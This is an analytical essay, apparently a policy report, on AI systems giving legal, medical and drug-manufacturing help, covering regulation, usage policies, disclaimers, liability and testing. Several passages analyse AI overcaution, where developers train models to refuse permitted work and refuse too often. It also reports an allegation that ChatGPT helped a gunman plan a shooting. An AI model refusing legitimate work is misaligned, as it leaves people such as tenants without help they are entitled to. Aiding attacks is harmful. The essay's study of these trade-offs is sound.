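Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In the Character.AI case in Florida, the judge declined to rule at that early stage that it did. The widow of a man killed in a mass shooting is now fighting OpenAI's use of the same free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

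Users may have a better free-speech argument than developers. People have a right to receive information, and someone who reads a chatbot's explanation of eviction law benefits whether or not software can "speak". The argument weakens when the system moves from explaining to acting, for example by filing a motion.

Laws against impersonation are the safest from these challenges. The government has wide power to punish people who attract customers by lying about having a licence, and a law that bans only the lie doesn't restrict the advice. That probably helps explain why legislators keep narrowing their bills to impersonation, though incomplete advice from a chatbot that claims no false credentials is likely to be the more common danger.

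### Letting AI in under supervision

Some regulators let AI do licensed work under conditions. In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, an AI-based law firm that helps people and small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Garfield can take a claim from a polite first letter to the small-claims court. It needs the client's approval for each step, and it isn't allowed to suggest case law, which removes the most obvious way it could invent citations. Named solicitors are responsible for its work, and the firm carries insurance.

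These conditions settle most of the questions in the Nippon Life case in advance. Everyone knows who is responsible, an injured client has someone to claim from, and the regulator can withdraw permission. However, they depend on the task being narrow. A regulator can examine how one system handles unpaid invoices, but it can't examine how ChatGPT handles every question someone might ask.

Utah has run a broader experiment, called a regulatory sandbox, since 2020. The state's Supreme Court lets approved companies offer legal services that the usual rules would forbid if they report data on their services and complaints. Clients have reported little harm, which is encouraging. But most early participants still relied on lawyers, so the results bear more on who may own a law firm than on AI. Complaint data also omit mistakes that clients never notice.

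Utah went further in medicine in January 2026, when it began a pilot with Doctronic, a health-technology company, in which AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention-deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

Such a review can catch common errors but not rare ones. If doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). Over 100,000 renewals, that would be up to 1,200 mistakes. Doctors could reduce this uncertainty by continuing to check a random sample after the first 250. To decide whether the mistakes are acceptable, Utah would also need to know how often doctors make similar mistakes and how many patients would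 otherwise have run out of their medicine.

Utah's pilot and the approval of Garfield both admit a product that a responsible company has agreed to put under supervision. Neither helps a regulator find an amateur who uses an ordinary chatbot without applying for approval. Approved services might still reduce the number of such amateurs, because a shopkeeper with an unpaid invoice has less reason to improvise with ChatGPT if a cheap, insured service can do the job.

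Supervised AI could also lead to many new claims. Forrest warns that creditors and landlords who would never have hired a lawyer could use AI to file huge numbers of collection cases. Garfield was designed to make small debts worth pursuing, which helps a plumber whose customer refuses to pay but harms someone who doesn't owe the money, ignores the letters and loses by default. Regulators should therefore measure client satisfaction and also count how many defendants never respond and how many of the claims against them turn out to be wrong.

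## What AI developers can do

Regulators usually see an amateur's work only after it has been produced, and they often never see it. An AI developer can act earlier, because its model is already involved when the amateur first asks for help. The developer of Purolea's agent had a chance to alert the firm to process validation while the procedures were still drafts.

Developers can influence what amateurs do mainly by writing usage policies, which set the rules for what customers may do with their models, and by training the models to answer in particular ways.

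### Whom the usage policies bind

The main rules on licensed work are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November; Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November; Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024); and Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers.

| Developer | Whom the main rule binds | Who has to be involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone who builds or offers an AI tool that gives other people advice requiring a licence | A licensed professional, to an "appropriate" extent |
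| Anthropic | Anyone who uses its models to advise or decide about an individual in a high-risk field | A qualified person who reviews the advice before the individual gets it |
| Google | Anyone who automates decisions that harm individual rights in fields such as healthcare, law and finance | A human supervisor |
| Microsoft | Business customers whose applications make decisions that could seriously affect or injure someone | Someone providing "appropriate human oversight" |

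The previous version of OpenAI's usage policy banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. Many users thought this meant ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, but it kept answering them. The new wording covers only "building or offering AI tools" that advise others. A tenant can therefore ask ChatGPT about an eviction, but a startup that sells an eviction chatbot needs "appropriate involvement" from a licensed professional, a term OpenAI doesn't define. It could mean that a lawyer reads every answer, or only that a lawyer approved the design once.

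Anthropic's rule is more specific. The qualified person must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. Customers must also tell the person receiving the advice that AI helped produce it. The rule covers preparing court papers for someone to file, recommending particular investments and adjusting a patient's medication. It seems aimed at people who advise others, so someone who asks Claude about their own rash probably isn't breaking it.

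Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly requires a professional for work like Purolea's. OpenAI requires human review before customers automate high-stakes steps involving "product safety components", but the reviewer doesn't have to be qualified, so the factory's owner could do it. Anthropic exempts business operations that don't give advice or make decisions about a specific individual, and a cleaning procedure doesn't concern a specific individual.

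Anthropic has rules for AI that controls factory equipment if a fault could injure the public, for example through "defective products". If Claude ran a drug factory's mixing tank, a qualified person would have to be able to stop it at any time, and a separate controller would have to enforce the safety limits. These rules apparently don't apply if Claude only writes the mixing instructions and a worker follows them, although the tablets could be just as defective.

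Some other terms are so broad that few people are likely to follow them. TechRound reports that Meta tells most users not to let its AI's output inform decisions about medicine, finance, law or pharmaceuticals. That rule would have covered Purolea, but it would also cover a pharmacist who looks up a drug interaction. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred software developers from using its models to provide any medical advice. Microsoft's October 2025 consumer terms described its Copilot assistant as "for entertainment purposes only", which a spokesperson later called "legacy language", according to ITPro.

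The policies are much clearer about fake credentials. OpenAI prohibits its customers from suggesting that the AI itself holds a professional qualification. Anthropic bans misrepresenting credentials, and Google bans misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health. Advertisements like the ones with MEDVi's invented doctors would clearly break Anthropic's and Google's rules.

### Rules that are hard to enforce

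OpenAI can cut off customers who break its rules. Anthropic may warn violators or slow or suspend their access, and Google notifies them and may restrict repeat offenders. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives fraud and other dangerous or illegal activities as examples of what the company looks for, but doesn't mention unlicensed advice.

None of the four companies seems to publish how many customers it has punished for offering advice in licensed fields without involving a professional. OpenAI does publish some figures about violence. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in that quarter but gave no baseline for comparison.

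Unlicensed advice is harder to detect than a request for bomb-making instructions, because the violation is the absence of a licensed professional. A developer monitoring an eviction chatbot's answers can't tell whether a lawyer checks them before they reach the tenant. Until November 2022, OpenAI required customers to register the applications they built with its models, so it at least knew who was offering which services. It then replaced registration with monitoring.

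### What models actually tell people

Most models answer these questions readily, and their developers sell products for the same fields. OpenAI has ChatGPT Health, while Anthropic sells versions of Claude for healthcare and finance and offers a plug-in for legal work. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra by having it fill in a tax return, a task that Anthropic treats as high-risk when someone does it for a client.

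Medical disclaimers have become rarer in AI models' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions, asking each three times. For 2022, 26.3 percent of answers included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share kept falling after 2023.

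The paper also reports that disclaimers on answers about medical images fell to 1.05 percent, but this doesn't fit its own results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to between 26 and 69 percent of its answers, depending on the type of image, so the four models from 2025 should average about 10 percent.

Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is now very common. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models for advice on 19 mental health cases, each written three ways, as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking. About 85 percent of answers recommended consulting a professional, and the share was 95 percent when the question appeared to come from a patient or relative. Only 11 percent included a disclaimer. An AI system did the counting, and people who checked a sample of answers found somewhat fewer recommendations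 than it did.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91 percent of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2 percent. Developers could probably bring disclaimers back.

### Refusals and disclaimers

Suppose a small drug maker asks an agent for a full set of procedures for making antacid tablets, and nobody at the firm has heard of process validation. The developer could have trained the agent to refuse. The owner wouldn't learn about validation from a bare refusal, but some owners, left without procedures, would call a consultant. Others would ask for one document at a time. An agent has little reason to refuse a request for a single cleaning procedure, and a firm that collects its documents this way is even less likely to learn what is missing.

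The firm could also switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor it or cut it off. Let *d* be the share of refused firms that give up or hire an expert. Let *q* be the chance that the refusing model would have left out validation, and *r* the chance that its replacement does. Refusal reduces the number of incomplete files only if:

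(1 − *d*) × *r* < *q*

Suppose 10 percent of firms that use the better model end up without validation, compared with 30 percent of firms that use other models. If 100 firms use the better model, 10 end up without validation. If the model refuses them all and 20 give up, the other 80 switch and 24 of them end up without validation. Refusal would help only if more than two-thirds of the firms gave up. These numbers are invented, but a developer with an unusually careful model should be wary of sending amateurs elsewhere. If all models were equally good, refusal would reduce the number of incomplete files whenever any firm gave up, but it would also deprive experienced quality managers of a quick first draft.

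Disclaimers take little effort to add and wouldn't drive the firm away, but they wouldn't help it much. Nobody learns from "this is not professional advice" that a process needs to be validated. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice and found that moving the disclaimer or making it bold had no significant effect on how much they said it influenced them. Some took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest.

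That experiment is weak evidence. It was small, and people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the question evidently wasn't measuring influence.

A specific warning would be much more useful. The firm would have learned exactly what it needed to know from a warning such as "These procedures don't include process validation, which you must do before selling the tablets." But to write that, a model must first notice that process validation is missing, which is harder than writing the warning.

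### Professional review and credential checks

Developers could extend their review rules to procedures for making drugs. This would work if the firm complied, because a competent reviewer would notice the missing validation. The fee might be modest, like the $150 for legal review in the Vermont immigration cases, if a consultant only has to check a good draft.

Federal law already required Purolea's quality unit to review its procedures, but the firm didn't do this properly. An owner who hasn't read the drug regulations is unlikely to have read an AI company's usage policy. If the agent asks whether a qualified person will review the documents, the owner can sincerely say yes without knowing what qualifications the reviewer needs.

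A developer could check credentials itself before giving full help. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and can relax some safeguards for customers approved through them. Microsoft limits certain services to approved customers. For law or medicine, a developer could check the user's name and licence number against the state's public register.

Drug manufacturing has no register of licensed individuals for an AI developer to check, because people don't need a personal licence to write factory procedures. The developer could ask for the factory's FDA registration, but registration doesn't mean the FDA has approved the factory. A quality manager's CV would be more informative, but someone would have to read it, and an agent could write a convincing fake. A strict check would probably lead an honest small firm to use another developer's model that didn't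 require one.

Credential checks also shut out unlicensed people who have a right to do the work themselves, such as self-represented litigants. Checks would suit tools that only professionals need, like one that prepares drawings for an engineer to seal.

Models already adjust their answers, if crudely, to whoever seems to be asking. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, the clinicians' questions were in terse medical shorthand and the patients' were in casual English with spelling mistakes. The models more often gave doses to clinicians and hedged advice to patients. Anyone can imitate the shorthand, so this doesn't stop people who are determined to get around it, while honest patients get less information.

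### Limits on filing and submitting

A developer could let an agent prepare a document but require a person to approve it before the agent sends it. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes submissions requires something like this. An agent could also slow down after an unusual number of court filings and ask whether the judge has already decided the question.

These limits delay the user by only a few minutes. Users can easily get around them by clicking "approve" without reading, or by copying the text and filing it themselves. The limits would help most with agents that work unattended, such as one that files hundreds of debt claims overnight.

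The drug maker's procedures would never trigger a limit of this kind, because the firm keeps them on its own premises and doesn't have to send them to anyone before starting production. But the firm does have to list its products with the FDA. If it asked the agent to submit the listing, the agent could first ask to see the validation report. This would probably have worked at Purolea if the firm had used an agent to submit its listing, but a firm that filled in the form by hand wouldn't be asked for the report.

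### Mentioning requirements nobody asked about

The most promising measure is to train agents to bring up requirements the user hasn't mentioned. For the antacid request, the agent would establish that the firm plans to sell a drug in the United States and look up the current regulations and FDA guidance. It would compare them with the firm's documents and list whatever is missing at the top of its answer. Process validation would be on almost any such list. If the firm asked only for a cleaning procedure, the agent could ask whether the firm had started selling the drug.

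The study by Flathers and colleagues suggests that models often leave out important information that they can give when asked about it. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When patients asked whether the models would recommend any medication, 79 percent of answers recommended lisdexamfetamine. When patients asked what the models would recommend in general, only 18 percent did, compared with 92 percent of the answers to clinicians.

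Part of that gap may come from the wording, because the clinicians' version named the diagnosis. Leaving the drug out is also defensible when the model has told the patient to see a doctor, who would have to prescribe it anyway. But the founder of a drug factory may have no such expert to consult, and may also get the shorter answer if models treat a founder who writes in plain English the way they treat patients.

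Four of the 41 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, mentioned the drug to clinicians, relatives and patients alike. Other models recommended it when asked about medication, so they evidently had the information. Developers can probably train models to mention the drug more consistently, without waiting for models with more medical knowledge.

When an agent mentions requirements the founder didn't ask about, its answers get longer, and the founder may ignore a list of 30 items if only five matter. The agent could put the requirements that apply before the first sale at the top and leave the rest for later. It will also raise some false alarms, which take time and perhaps a consultant's fee, but a few are well worth it for a product that customers will swallow.

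A firm might still respond to the list by asking the agent to write the missing validation report. The agent should draft the validation plan but refuse to invent the results. Refusing does very little harm, because no honest user needs results from tests that nobody ran. A dishonest firm could get invented results from an open-weight model, but the agent would at least have told an honest firm that the tests were necessary.

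Unlike a general refusal, this gives most firms no reason to switch models. An owner who only wants to hear that the factory is ready might still switch, but Purolea told investigators it was trying to comply.

### Strangers, and people with no alternative

Supporters of tighter restrictions can point out that the people who take a contaminated tablet never agreed to let an amateur make it. Developers can also do harm on a large scale. If a popular agent tends to leave out validation, hundreds of firms could leave it out too.

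The case against restriction is strongest for people who are handling their own problems and can't afford help. If an AI refuses to help a tenant answer an eviction notice, the tenant may not answer it at all. Wu and colleagues made the same point about medicine when they calculated that doing nothing was more dangerous than following the advice of any model they tested.

Restrictions would also give private companies a lot of power over who may enter a field. A licensing board operates under a public statute and courts can review its decisions, but a founder whom a model refuses can't appeal to anyone. Developers might also refuse too often, because they could be sued over a disaster but would earn only the usual subscription fee for helping a tenant keep a home.

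Developers should probably consider first who bears the risk and then what the person would do without AI. The tenant mainly risks their own home and may have nobody else to ask. The drug maker puts strangers at risk and could hire a consultant or stay out of the business. A homeowner who wants to remove a wall falls between them, because visitors and later owners will walk under the beam, but an engineer's visit costs far less than a lawsuit. An agent could help this homeowner plan the work and prepare questions for the engineer, but decline to give a final beam size.

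AI developers have better reason to restrict particular steps, such as inventing test results or releasing an untested batch, but the points above don't justify refusing the drug maker outright while other models will help.

### Who pays for an omission

Developers' terms put most of the risk on the user. OpenAI's users accept that they rely on its output at their "sole risk", according to Windows Central, and xAI's users must cover the company's losses from certain claims. Microsoft's terms make Copilot users "solely responsible" for tasks it carries out for them (Microsoft, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way to shift liability.

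These terms can't bind someone who never agreed to them, such as a patient poisoned by a tablet. The patient could try to sue the agent's developer, and the developer could then ask the drug maker to reimburse it. But a small drug maker facing claims from many patients would soon run out of money, so the developer can't count on being reimbursed.

Liability can make safety checks financially worthwhile for developers. Suppose an omission causes $1 million of harm in one of every 50,000 jobs, an average of $20 per job. Checking each job for missing requirements costs $2 and prevents three-quarters of the harm, or $15 per job. The check is worth doing, but a developer that bears none of the harm saves nothing by doing it. If courts made the developer pay for 20 percent of the harm, the check would save it $3 per job, more than the $2 it costs.

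Full liability could lead developers to refuse valuable work. Even with the check, each job carries $5 of expected harm. If the developer earns $6 from a job before the costs of the check and the expected harm, it loses $1 by accepting, so it may refuse work worth hundreds of dollars to the customer. It could charge more for risky jobs, but that is awkward when most customers pay a flat monthly fee.

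Courts could also encourage the wrong precautions. If a disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, developers will add disclaimers, which are cheaper than finding omissions. A developer that measures its models' omissions may worry that a plaintiff will use the results to prove it knew about the danger. Legislators could reduce that worry by limiting punitive damages for companies that test their models, publish the results and fix the serious problems they find.

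An insurer that covers a developer has good reason to ask for such tests, because it can't set a sensible premium without knowing how often the agent leaves something out. Narrow products like Garfield are easier to insure than ChatGPT, for the same reason they are easier to regulate. Insurers also worry that one model's mistake could produce thousands of claims at once, as a flood can.

The drug maker's insurer might do more good. Before covering the firm's products, it could ask for the validation report or a consultant's review. The firm would then learn about validation from the insurance form, whichever AI model it had used. This check would miss firms that sell without insurance, unless the shops that stock their products require them to have it.

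### What developers could publish

Developers could most usefully measure how often novices who use an agent produce work that lacks something essential. A developer could recruit 200 people with no experience of drug manufacturing and ask them to prepare to start an antacid business with the agent's help. Quality specialists would then check each person's final documents against a full list of requirements, without knowing which model had helped. The developer would publish the share of participants whose documents lacked each important item.

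If 10 percent of the files lacked validation, a test with 200 people would put the true rate at roughly 6 to 14 percent. That is enough to tell a bad agent from a decent one, but not to rank two good ones. The developer should also have the model do the whole task alone. If the model almost always includes validation when working alone, but novices using it often end up without validation, the developer needs to improve how the model works with users rather than what it knows.

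Recruiting real novices to test every new version is expensive. Developers could supplement those tests by copying the design that Flathers and colleagues used. They would write the same request twice, once as an experienced quality manager would and once as a first-time founder would, and compare what the agent tells each of them without being asked. Thousands of such requests would cost little. Developers should name the exact version they tested, because many models can change without customers noticing. Only five of the 41 models in that study had a fixed, dated version.

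Developers might train their models to pass a published list of requirements and neglect everything else. Outside testers could prevent this by keeping some tasks secret and changing them each year, for example by replacing the antacid factory with a sunscreen maker or a small investment adviser.

Developers could also help find out whether AI brings people into these fields who would otherwise have stayed out. They could ask a random sample of users who request factory procedures or court papers whether they had done such work before, and what they would have done without the agent. Some people would answer carelessly or lie, but even a rough answer would be better than anything regulators have now. To protect privacy, the company should publish only totals.
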